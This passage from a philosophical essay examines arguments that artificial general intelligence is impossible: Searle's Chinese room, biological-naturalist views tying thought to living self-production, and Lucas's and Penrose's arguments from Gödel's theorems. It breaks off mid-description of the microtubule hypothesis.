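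Searle traced the failure to the nature of programs. A program consists of rules about the shapes of symbols, so it has "only a syntax but no semantics". It lacks intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them about something. For example, the belief that it is raining is about the weather, whatever words someone uses to express it.

### Whether the room understands

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. If someone says that a Chinese-speaking subsystem has formed inside him, Searle replies that his English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers,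 while the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objects that, by the same reasoning, his stomach would understand things too, since it takes things in, transforms them and puts something out.

Searle's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. Suppose the rules encode a chess program, with the moves disguised as numbers. By following them, Searle could beat a strong player without knowing that he was playing chess. Something in the arrangement would be good at chess, though Searle would not recognize the skill as his own. A system might understand Chinese in the same way. Searle would rightly object that this assumes what it needs to prove, but so does his claim that the Chinese subsystem knows nothing about hamburgers.

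The scale of the task also makes the example hard to judge. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce one word. Slowness alone doesn't prevent understanding, but few people can reliably imagine what someone who had memorised 100 billion numbers would contain.

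Researchers at Yale offered the robot reply, which suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle pointed out that this concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands back move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and still understands nothing. His answer again depends on examining the man and not the whole robot. Unlike the room, the robot has symbols that are caused by hamburgers and symbols that cause it to reach for them. Searle's ignorance inside the robot doesn't settle whether causes of this kind can give a symbol its meaning.

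The brain simulator reply is closest to the argument from emulation. In it, a program copies, synapse by synapse, the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse, until the Chinese answers come out. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's "causal properties", meaning its ability to produce understanding.

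Searle's example of the water pipes is weaker evidence than it seems, because no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either, yet the speaker does. Searle needs a relevant difference between neurons and pipes, but he does not say which properties of neurons matter. He regarded that as an empirical question, like whether something chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. The same difficulty arises if a surgeon replaces neurons with silicon chips, since the patient would go on speaking Chinese whether or not the chips had those properties.

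Others combined the three replies by imagining one robot with a simulated human brain and human behaviour. Searle conceded that people would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with a mind, but he thought they should change their view on learning that a formal program produced its behaviour.

### Searle's own use of the vitalism comparison

Searle did not take a vitalist view of the brain. According to LaPorte, he compared the puzzle of consciousness with the old puzzle of life in several works. In 1984 he wrote that it should seem no more mysterious that the "grey and white oatmeal-textured substance of the brain" is conscious than that other matter is alive. He thought that learning how the processes work dispels the mystery in both cases. LaPorte's criticism of the analogy is mainly a reply to Searle.

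Searle could consistently use the analogy while rejecting strong AI, because vitalists were wrong about what matter can do, and a program isn't matter. He wrote that "only a machine could think", and he counted brains as machines. He saw no objection in principle to an artificial machine that thinks, if it had neurons like ours or another chemistry with the same powers. His view is a form of biological naturalism, which holds that minds are natural products of specific biological processes that computation alone does not supply. The Chinese room is therefore an argument only against the claim that a program is enough for a mind.

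### Simulation and duplication

Searle also objected that a simulation of something is not the thing itself. A simulated fire burns nothing down, so he asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He thought love and pain were no harder or easier to simulate than thinking, since in each case a computer needs only the right input, the right output and a program in between.

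A simulated calculator gives real sums, but Searle replied that a computer that prints 4 in answer to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, even a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation" on the view Searle calls weak AI. People can still use the answer, so the question for each activity is what a simulation produces and what it might lack.

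| Activity | What a simulation produces | What it lacks, or may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Raining | A description of a storm | Water |
| Adding | The correct sum | Knowledge of what the numerals mean |
| Proving a theorem | A proof that others can check | A grasp of what the theorem is about |
| Planning a journey | A route that people can follow | A wish to arrive |
| Understanding a story | Correct answers about it | Knowledge of what the words refer to |
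| Being in pain | Groans and reports of pain | The feeling |

Simulating a proof, like simulating addition, can produce a real result. A proof is valid if each line follows from earlier lines or from the axioms, and a mathematician can check this without knowing who or what wrote it. So a program that simulates a mathematician well enough to print a valid proof has proved the theorem, in the sense that matters to anyone who wants to know whether it is true.

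Planning is less simple because the word has two meanings. One is working out which steps lead to a goal, and a program's route gets a traveller to the station as well as a friend's does. The other is intending to reach the goal, which requires a desire, and Searle would deny that a program has any. Yet a program that selects steps towards a goal, detects when one fails and selects another does what a human planner does, whether or not it has desires.

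"Understanding" also has more than one meaning. People judge that a student understands a story if the student can retell it in other words, answer new questions about it, notice a contradiction, and apply its lesson elsewhere. These are functions, and a machine that simulates them actually performs them. People may also mean that the words are about something for the student, which is the subject of Searle's argument, or that the student has the experience of grasping them, which is the subject of Chalmers's. If either is part of sapience, a machine might be an AGI and still not think in the full sense.

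To use the Chinese room as an argument against AGI, someone would have to name a task that nobody can learn or perform without the kind of understanding Searle had in mind. His story contains no such task. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and the rules could even allow for learning new words by telling him to record unfamiliar symbols in a notebook and consult them later.

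## The view that only living things can think

Searle said that a thinking machine would need the same powers as neurons, but he didn't say which of their properties matter. Several biologists and philosophers have since proposed that the important property is being alive. Unlike a computer, a living cell has to keep rebuilding itself. If thinking depends on that difference, a computer program can at most imitate thinking.

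### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system continually regenerates its own parts, and also maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains the idea with a free-living cell:

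1. Enzymes turn food into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
2. The proteins fold into their working shapes and the fats assemble into a membrane. Both processes need a surrounding fluid of the right composition.
3. Transport proteins in the membrane keep the fluid that way by controlling what enters and leaves.
4. The enzymes and transport proteins that do all this work also come from steps 1 and 2.

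An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Biologists call anything that steers a process without being consumed by it a constraint. A system has organisational closure if its constraints produce one another, so that each depends on others in the system and helps to produce at least one other. Such a system can still depend on outside supplies, as a cell depends on a constant supply of food. A candle flame also needs fuel, but it lacks closure because it doesn't make the wick that delivers the fuel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, contrasts cells with factories, which take in materials and turn out cars but do not produce themselves.

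### Goals of one's own

Jaeger thinks that self-production gives organisms their goals. A bacterium that stops taking in food falls apart, so food is good for it and poison is bad. A program does no work to stay in existence. Someone can store it, erase it and reload it years later, and it will run as well as before. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals.
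2. Only a system that produces and maintains itself has goals of its own.
3. Programs do not produce themselves. People supply their objectives, their data and the computers they run on.
4. So a program can only mimic an agent, and does not have general intelligence.

He calls AGI "extremely unlikely" within the present approach to AI, which relies on algorithms. He does not claim to have proved that AGI is impossible.

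Premise 1 comes from Herbert Roitblat's list of seven characteristics. Jaeger accepts that programmers can formalise reasoning, problem solving and at least some kinds of learning. He denies that they can formalise the other four: common sense, setting goals, dealing with ill-defined situations and creating new representations of knowledge. But a machine that can learn whatever people can learn is an AGI whether or not its goals are its own. Translating a letter takes as much skill when a client asks for it as when the translator chooses it.

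Premise 2 is plausible for bacteria, but self-maintenance does much less to explain why someone would spend ten years on a mathematical proof. Bacteria also don't choose their goals. Natural selection shaped those goals, much as training shapes what a program does. Jaeger could answer that nobody intended a bacterium's goal and that the bacterium's own organisation now sustains it. This difference is real, but it concerns where a goal comes from, not how intelligently a system can pursue it.

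Jaeger also holds that programs should be unable to work out for themselves what is relevant to a problem, which makes his view easier to test. He borrows a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world", someone has already defined every problem. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce or misleading and most problems are ill-defined, so they have to find out what is relevant. A program that searched for the relevant facts would need a limit to its search, and to set that limit it would already have to know what was relevant. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture the ability to find out what is relevant, which they attribute to every organism.

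Yet Jaeger says that bacteria distinguish food from poison by mechanisms that evolved. Bacteria that responded to the wrong chemicals died out, so the survivors never had to work out what was relevant. Training an AI system also discards settings that lead to bad results, and could solve the problem of relevance in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues compare finding what is relevant to Darwinian evolution, with strategies competing. They deny that it is an algorithm because an organism's goals, actions and surroundings keep changing one another, but two programs can also keep rewriting each other's rules and still be programs.

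Jaeger and his colleagues also say that algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance. Yet GPT-6 Astra did fairly well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a program has to infer the goal. Jaeger could reply that the test is still a small world, because its designers fixed the rules. Even so, Astra had to find out what mattered in each environment, which they say an algorithm never has to do.

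### New uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, share this view of agency and add an argument about invention. They start from the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, something in the surroundings that helps or hinders an agent. A step, for example, affords climbing. One of their examples is an engine block:

1. A manufacturer makes the block to power a car. Someone could also use it as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts.
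2. These uses depend on different properties. A paperweight only has to be heavy, but a coconut cracker needs a hard corner.
3. So nobody can deduce one use from another.
4. New goals and new objects keep creating new uses, so nobody can list them all in advance.
5. An algorithm can work only with the categories its programmers gave it, and with whatever follows from them.
6. So an algorithm cannot discover a truly new use.

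They then imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only the block, which it uses as a paperweight. Moving about at random, the robot may bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, and perhaps that it has moved to the left. How could the robot know which of these facts will help? If the solution takes several steps, the robot can't tell after each one whether it is any closer, so it will succeed only by luck.

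Step 3 is correct, but a program can work out uses from an object's properties without deducing them from other uses. Suppose the robot has no list of uses, only the shapes, weights and strengths of objects and the laws of mechanics. The pressure of a blow is

P = F/A

where *F* is the force and *A* the area of contact. If a coconut strikes a flat side over 10 square centimetres, or a corner over a tenth of a square centimetre, the same force produces a hundred times more pressure at the corner. A program that simulates dropping the coconut in different places can therefore find the corner, even if its programmers never thought of using an engine block this way. From the same description it can work out that a bottle 7.5 centimetres wide fits into a cylinder 8.5 centimetres wide.

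Roli and colleagues could reply that shape, weight and strength are also a fixed set of categories, and that some future use will depend on a property outside that set, such as magnetism. But a robot can learn new categories from a camera, which supplies only the brightness and colour of each point, much as a retina does. They object that engineers still choose the training data and the measure of success. Evolution likewise determined what human eyes can detect and much of what people find rewarding, yet people still invent new uses for things.

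Step 4 also doesn't rule out an algorithm that could do the job. Nobody can list every prime number, but a short program can recognise any of them. Unlike primes, uses have no definition that settles what counts as one, but programs can recognise cats in photographs even though nobody has exactly defined what a cat looks like.

Roli and colleagues also say that an AI program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, not on the history of its own organisation. A forum comment in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model's weights are such a history, since the model acquired them in training.

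An engineer could test the argument with a real robot and some coconuts. But if the robot succeeded, Roli and colleagues could say that the new use was already implicit in its program. They say this about Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some of these programs have evolved into parasites or predators, but Roli and colleagues do not count this as true novelty, because the programmers had implicitly allowed for it. By that standard, nothing that life on Earth has done is truly novel either, because the laws of chemistry implicitly allowed for it. Their better evidence is that evolution in such simulations tends to stall at some level of complexity. This could be a limit on all algorithms, but it could also happen because the simulated worlds are much smaller and simpler than the Earth.

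### Rosen's claim that no model is complete

Jaeger concedes that a program could emulate self-production, and he calls it "trivially true" that computers can approximate physical processes. A good enough approximation of a person would do that person's intellectual work. But Jaeger argues that any simulation of an organism must fall short, citing the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who developed the claim between the 1950s and his 1991 book *Life Itself*.

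Rosen represented an organism by three processes, each of which produces something:

- f: A → B
- Φ: B → H(A, B)
- β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

The first process, *f*, is metabolism, which turns materials *A* into products *B*. H(A, B) is the set of all processes that could turn *A* into *B*. Repair, Φ, uses the products to make a new *f*, and β uses *f* to make a new Φ. Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions the products *B* can serve as β. Every process that makes something is then itself made inside the organism. Roli and colleagues treat this as equivalent to organisational closure.

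They report that Rosen proved that a system of this kind "has no largest model". Any formal model leaves out something the system can do. A modeller can add the missing behaviour, but the extended model will leave out something else.

Some readers concluded that no computer could simulate such a system. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart showed that one could, by expressing Rosen's diagram in the lambda calculus. Church used this system to define calculation, and its functions can operate on other functions. Walter Fontana and Leo Buss had used similar methods in the 1990s to model systems whose operations change their own rules. The identity function shows that circularity need not prevent computation. It returns its input unchanged, so I(x) = x, and therefore I(I) = I, where the same function is the machine, the material and the product.

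Roli and colleagues accept that Rosen's diagram can run on a computer, and say he meant only that any given model will always leave out some behaviours. But it doesn't follow that some behaviour is left out of every model. For every whole number there is a larger one, yet no whole number is larger than all the others. Similarly, each behaviour of an organism might appear in some model, even if no single model includes them all. An AGI also needs only the human range of intellectual abilities and does not have to be a complete model of a human being. Rosen's result does not show that any of those abilities are among the behaviours a model must leave out.

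### Seth on consciousness and intelligence

Seth defends a form of biological naturalism in which only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. In the theory of perception he favours, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Predictions about the outside world help people find out what is there, while those about the inside of the body mainly help to control it, for example by adjusting blood pressure when someone stands up. Seth thinks that emotions and moods depend on this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

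The regulation extends down to individual cells, which also have to keep themselves intact. Seth connects these levels through the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Free energy, *F*, is a quantity that is never lower than the improbability of the signals *s* that an organism receives:

F ≥ −ln p(s)

Here *p(s)* is the probability of those signals according to the organism's model of itself and its surroundings. An organism that keeps *F* low tends to stay in the states it needs for survival. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception may reduce free energy in the same physical sense, but he acknowledges that scientists still dispute this and that his whole case might be wrong.

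Seth's argument is mainly about consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and writes that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as the real thing. Computers do play chess, for example. He adds, more tentatively, that some forms of intelligence may depend on biological processes that no computer can simulate well enough. He notes that current AI is weak at some abilities that seem connected with consciousness in humans, such as learning from a few examples, but he thinks engineers could build useful abilities like these in ways that make consciousness unlikely.

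Some of Seth's points bear on the thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces neurons with chips. Nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain, passes through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some neurons may also fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, which would tie their signals to their metabolism. These points make the chip very hard to build, but they are less of a problem for a simulation, which can calculate the movement of a gas along with everything else. Seth accepts that computers can simulate any mechanism at least approximately.

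He also contrasts how computation and life depend on time. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as saying that a computation stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between steps. Organisms can't pause like that. This difference may matter for experience, but for intelligence it seems to mean only that a machine must run fast enough.

Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, go further than Seth and argue that only working brains think. In their view, thinking is an activity of brains, as burning is an activity of fires, and like Searle, they deny that simulating either one produces the real thing. They imagine a computer model of themselves that could take their place at any cocktail party and write the rest of their article, but deny that it would think. If the model could also learn as they do, it would be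 an AGI by any definition based on performance.

### Whether these views revive vitalism

The claim that life has something no computer program can have sounds like vitalism, but these writers all reject the comparison. Jaeger says that organisms contain the same elements as other matter and obey the same laws, and differ only in how their processes are organised. Jaeger and colleagues deny that their account is "mystifying or obscurantist". Roli and colleagues explain that an organism's goals do not act backwards in time or require awareness, because even a bacterium's organisation tends to keep it alive. Seth says he needs no "neo-vitalistic magic" and allows that living things might not need to be carbon-based.

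Driesch also believed that he was doing science, so such denials don't settle the matter. It is more useful to ask whether the view specifies a mechanism, whether it predicts something that a machine will fail to do, and whether an engineered system could have the property in question. Driesch gave no mechanism for entelechy, and no engineer could have built it into a system.

| View | Mechanism | What a machine should fail to do | Could engineers build it? |
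|---|---|---|---|
| Only self-producing systems have goals | Organisational closure, with chemical detail for a cell | Set its own goals and find what is relevant in ill-defined situations | Yes, probably from living material |
| No algorithm can find truly new uses | Closure explains why organisms have goals, but not how anyone thinks of a new use | Discover a use that was not implicit in its program | Yes, perhaps in robots built from living cells |
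| Organisms have no complete model | An abstract circle of causes | Nothing specific, since each model leaves out something different | Yes, if people can build a complete cell |
| Only living things are conscious | Self-production and regulation of the body by prediction | Feel anything, though it might perform every task | Yes, and not necessarily from carbon |

Jaeger and Seth differ from Driesch in their answers about engineering. Driesch argued that no arrangement of physical parts could guide an embryo, whereas Jaeger and Seth think the right physical arrangement produces agency or consciousness. Their views are closer to those of the Montpellier physicians, who also emphasised organisation.

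Their predictions are less satisfactory because they are hard to test. Roli and colleagues can dismiss almost any success as implicit in the program, and Seth's main claim is about experience, which nobody knows how to test for in a machine. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that biological naturalists often don't make clear which property computers lack or why it matters, and he puts the burden of proof on them.

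Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If engineers build machines with these properties, Seth could accept the machines as alive in the relevant sense, or he could look for another property they lack. Anyone who repeatedly looked for another property would be retreating as the vitalists did.

Seth himself uses the history of vitalism to support his view. He expects consciousness to seem less mysterious as scientists learn to explain, predict and control its properties, just as life did. He calls the analogy imperfect. It supports a biological explanation of consciousness only if biology turns out to provide one.

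### Machines that maintain themselves

If thinking requires self-production, a thinking machine would have to be partly alive. That would rule out AGI on ordinary computers but not AGI in general, because people might build machines from living tissue or from some new material that rebuilds itself. Roli and colleagues accept this and suggest robots made of biological cells. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

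According to Jaeger, an artificial system that made its own hardware would need three things that don't yet exist: a design that gives it goals of its own, a kind of computing that does not separate software from hardware, and much more adaptable materials. He doubts engineers will have any of them soon. Seth thinks a robot could have a simpler kind of self-regulation if it had to maintain its energy supply and its structure. But it would not be autopoietic unless it also made its own parts.

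Michael Levin's group of biologists started with living cells instead, assembling frog cells into "xenobots" and human windpipe cells into "anthrobots". Both move about, although such cells normally stay in place. The cells came from animals and could already produce themselves, so nobody had to build that ability. SpudCell's makers did assemble a cell, but it lacked organisational closure because it depended on bacteria for the ribosomes that make its proteins.

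It is also unclear how much of its own maintenance a thinker would have to do. A patient who depends on dialysis and is fed through a drip can still learn a language. So if self-production matters to thinking, it probably matters mainly in the brain's own cells. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's article, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Such hybrids could also help to answer the question about intelligence, because researchers already connect living neurons to ordinary computers and could compare what these hybrids learn with what silicon learns alone.

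## Arguments from Gödel's theorem

Few arguments against AGI rest on a specific task that people can do and digital computers cannot. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he had found one in pure mathematics, and Penrose later based a theory of the brain on a similar argument. Both started from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a formal system for the whole numbers. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem covers every system F that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms and rules a computer could recognise. Feferman, in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, states it in two parts:

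- If F is consistent, there is a true sentence about whole numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove.
- If F also meets a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, F cannot disprove G(F) either.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so "number *y* codes a proof of formula number *x*" is a statement of arithmetic, much like "*y* is divisible by *x*". A sentence about numbers can therefore also be about what F proves. To make a sentence that is about itself, Gödel used a device that the philosopher W. V. Quine later imitated in English:

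> "Yields a sentence that F cannot prove when it follows its own quotation" yields a sentence that F cannot prove when it follows its own quotation.

Writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces the whole sentence again, so the sentence means that it cannot be proved in F. G(F) refers to itself in the same way, but with code numbers instead of quotation, which makes it an ordinary, though enormous, statement of arithmetic.

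Suppose F proves G(F). That proof can be checked line by line within F, so F also proves that the proof exists. But G(F) means that no such proof exists, so F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G(F), and since this is what G(F) means, G(F) is true.

This reasoning also works inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could prove its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which F can't do if it is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent system of this kind can prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency.

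### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(F) is true.
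4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. This holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Step 3 is where a human being supposedly sees a truth that the machine cannot prove.

An engineer could give the machine G(F) as an extra axiom, but Lucas replied that the improved machine would have a Gödel sentence of its own. He described the dispute as a game in which his opponent proposes a machine, he finds something it can't do, and the opponent may try again.

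Turing had anticipated this "mathematical objection" in 1950. He replied that people had asserted without proof that human beings are free of such limits, and that catching out one machine is not a triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answered that he doesn't need to triumph over them all at once, because one defect in each machine shows that none of them is the same as a mind. This answers Turing's second point, but not his point about human limits. If people have matching defects, the defect in each machine doesn't show that people differ from machines.

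To keep winning the game, Lucas also has to know at every round that the new machine is consistent. This is easy in the early rounds, but after infinitely many, his opponent can combine all the earlier systems into one, find the Gödel sentence of the result and start again. Feferman agrees with Penrose that no algorithm can carry this process through all of its stages. But nobody has shown that people can either, and at some stage the next system may be too complicated for anyone to judge whether it is consistent.

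### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Gödel's proof gives Lucas only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", which F can prove as well. To establish something F cannot, he has to know that F is consistent. Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas's F has to model an entire mind. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F might be as complex as the brain, and there is no reason to think anyone could tell whether such a system is consistent.

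Lucas tried to show that F is consistent without inspecting it. He argued that if F is a model of him, it is consistent as long as he is, and that he is consistent because sane people won't assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove every statement. He added that when people notice a contradiction in their beliefs, they give up one side of it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, and Lucas replied that human contradictions are more like occasional malfunctions. He admitted that nobody can formally prove their own consistency, but thought that informal arguments were good enough.

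People who resolve to remove contradictions from their beliefs may still not know whether any remain. In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege founded arithmetic on principles that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Lucas conceded that even simple arithmetic might conceivably prove inconsistent. A machine could also use his informal reasons for believing in consistency. A program could look for contradictions, withdraw statements that lead to them, and report that it is probably consistent, since Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof of its consistency.

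Reviewing Penrose's *Shadows of the mind*, Putnam (1995) added that a program that simulates a mathematician must be able to change its mind, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. For example, a program given any computation can at once answer "this never stops", then run the computation and change its answer if the computation stops. Its final answer is always right, although no program that sticks to its first answer could be right in every case. But nobody can tell whether the current answer is final. Mathematicians who accept a proof are in much the same position, since someone may yet find a mistake in it.

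Lucas said that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results. He was wrong if the machine's final answers are the ones that count.

### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas. He gave an example along these lines:

> Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

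The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, because Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Everyone else can assert it consistently, and so can a computer. The computer can therefore do something that Lucas can't, but nobody would conclude that it has a kind of mind that he lacks.

Critics wrote similar sentences about Penrose. In *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), the roboticist Hans Moravec offered "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, called it a travesty of his argument. He complained that such sentences resemble "This sentence is false", which contradicts itself, whereas G(F) is a definite statement about numbers. He was right about this difference, and the English sentences are not proofs about human beings. But they do answer step 4 of Lucas's argument, because a person can be unable to assert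 a truth about himself that is obvious to others. So the same difficulty in a machine doesn't show that it is less of a mind.

### Penrose's version

Penrose preferred to argue about computations. Let C<sub>q</sub>(n) be the computation that program number *q* performs on the number *n*. Suppose mathematicians use a procedure A to identify computations that never stop, and that A is sound, meaning that it stops on the pair (q, n) only if C<sub>q</sub>(n) never stops.

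1. Run A on pairs of equal numbers, (n, n). The result depends only on *n*, so this is the same as running some program on the list, number *k*. In other words, A(n, n) = C<sub>k</sub>(n).
2. Let *n* be *k*. Then A(k, k) = C<sub>k</sub>(k).
3. If A(k, k) stopped, C<sub>k</sub>(k) would never stop, because A is sound. But they are the same computation, so it cannot stop.
4. So C<sub>k</sub>(k) never stops, and A cannot establish this.

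Someone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and learn something that A can't establish. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers and Putnam accept this conclusion, but it leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound. Putnam imagines a program as long as the New York telephone book, which nobody could understand well enough to tell whether all its proofs were correct.

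In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are "absolutely unsolvable".

Penrose finds the unknowable algorithm far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general ability to understand. But such an ability could also be computational, and it could serve purposes it did not evolve for.

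He also argues that if engineers built such a program using a learning procedure they understood, they could work out the corresponding formal system. But they might work it out and still not know whether it was sound. Engineers know how they train language models but can explain little of what goes on inside them. Even so, AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

### Whether "I am sound" is a safe assumption

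Penrose had a further argument that most reviewers missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect an algorithm and see that it is sound. Chalmers's summary of it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning. Call this assumption "I am F".
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. So is F′, the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F.
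3. So I can see that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I reasoned only with F and the assumption "I am F", so F′ can prove whatever I can.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same argument applies to any other formal system.

Here the person claims to see the unprovable truth at step 3, and the claim depends on "I know that I am sound" in step 2. Chalmers, using an argument suggested by Daryl McCullough, shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction without any help from computers. Let S be the sentence "I am not certain of S". A mathematician who is certain of her own soundness could reason like this:

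1. If I were certain of S, I would also be certain that I was certain of it. But S means that I am not, so I would be certain of a contradiction.
2. I am sound, so I am never certain of a contradiction.
3. So I am not certain of S.
4. This is exactly what S means. So S is true, and now I am certain of it.

The reasoner is now certain of S, which, together with her first step, makes her certain of a contradiction. Because the argument never mentions programs or formal systems, Chalmers attributes the contradiction to her certainty that she is sound, not to the assumption that people compute. He says people may be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

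Penrose answered that such paradoxes arise only if a reasoner can judge any sentence. He imagined a being that judges only claims that a particular computation never stops, and always judges them correctly. This being could trust itself without contradiction, because S is not such a claim. Turing proved that no computer could be such a being. Restricting a computer to these claims also doesn't remove the contradiction, because "this program will never print S" is a claim that a computation never stops.

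This is a good reply to the charge that trusting oneself must be contradictory, but it doesn't complete Penrose's argument. Human mathematicians may not be computers, but they may also be computers that aren't entitled to complete certainty about their own soundness, and Penrose needs to rule that out. A computer could trust its methods as firmly as most people trust theirs, as long as it didn't claim to have proved them sound.

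Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges even the idea that a system can never prove its own consistency. His method takes any proof in Peano arithmetic and constructs a second proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the first does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that the method always works. Artemov argues that this is what the mathematician David Hilbert originally meant by a consistency proof. He accepts that Gödel's own consistency sentence remains unprovable because it is a stronger claim about all the objects that satisfy the axioms, including "infinite" numbers that correspond to no real proof.

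Artemov concludes that his result refutes the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that the method works, so the result also relies on an ordinary mathematical argument that the method is correct. But Lucas relied on informal arguments for his own consistency, so it would be unfair to deny a machine the use of this one.

### Real and ideal mathematicians

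Penrose agrees that mathematicians make mistakes, but his argument concerns what they could recognise in principle, given enough time to correct their errors. He thinks that calling this ideal unsound undermines all the science that depends on mathematics. Putnam replied that Penrose confuses a program for an ideal mathematician's brain with a program for a real one. The difference matters because AGI only has to match real people, who don't have an ideal mathematician's unlimited time and perfect reliability.

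Maudlin objected that a finite look-up table could reproduce everything one person will ever say or write. Penrose answered that the table would be unreasonably large, and that whoever filled it in would have to understand the mathematics. Both are reasons nobody could build the table, but the table would still be possible in principle.

One can reject the argument without believing that minds are computers. Feferman called a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians rely on insight rather than mechanical searches through proofs, but he said that Penrose's argument did not strengthen his view. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, denies that present neural networks can ever become AGI but also argues against the Gödelian argument. The logician Martin Davis, who thought that brains are also subject to incompleteness, wrote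 that Gödel's theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion", according to *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of his work.

### Penrose's proposal about the brain

If human understanding is not computable, something in the brain must do what no computer can. Penrose looks for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but a measurement always finds only one of them. Penrose proposes that gravity makes superpositions unstable, so that they collapse without any measurement after a time of about

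τ ≈ ħ/E

where *E* is an energy that depends on how differently the mass is arranged in the combined states. For a superposition to last 25 milliseconds, roughly one cycle of a fast brain rhythm, *E* must be about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules.

With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose placed this process in microtubules, tiny tubes of the protein tubulin that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for transport. Their account has four steps:

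1. Tubulin molecules in many microtubules, across thousands of neurons, enter a shared superposition of different shapes.
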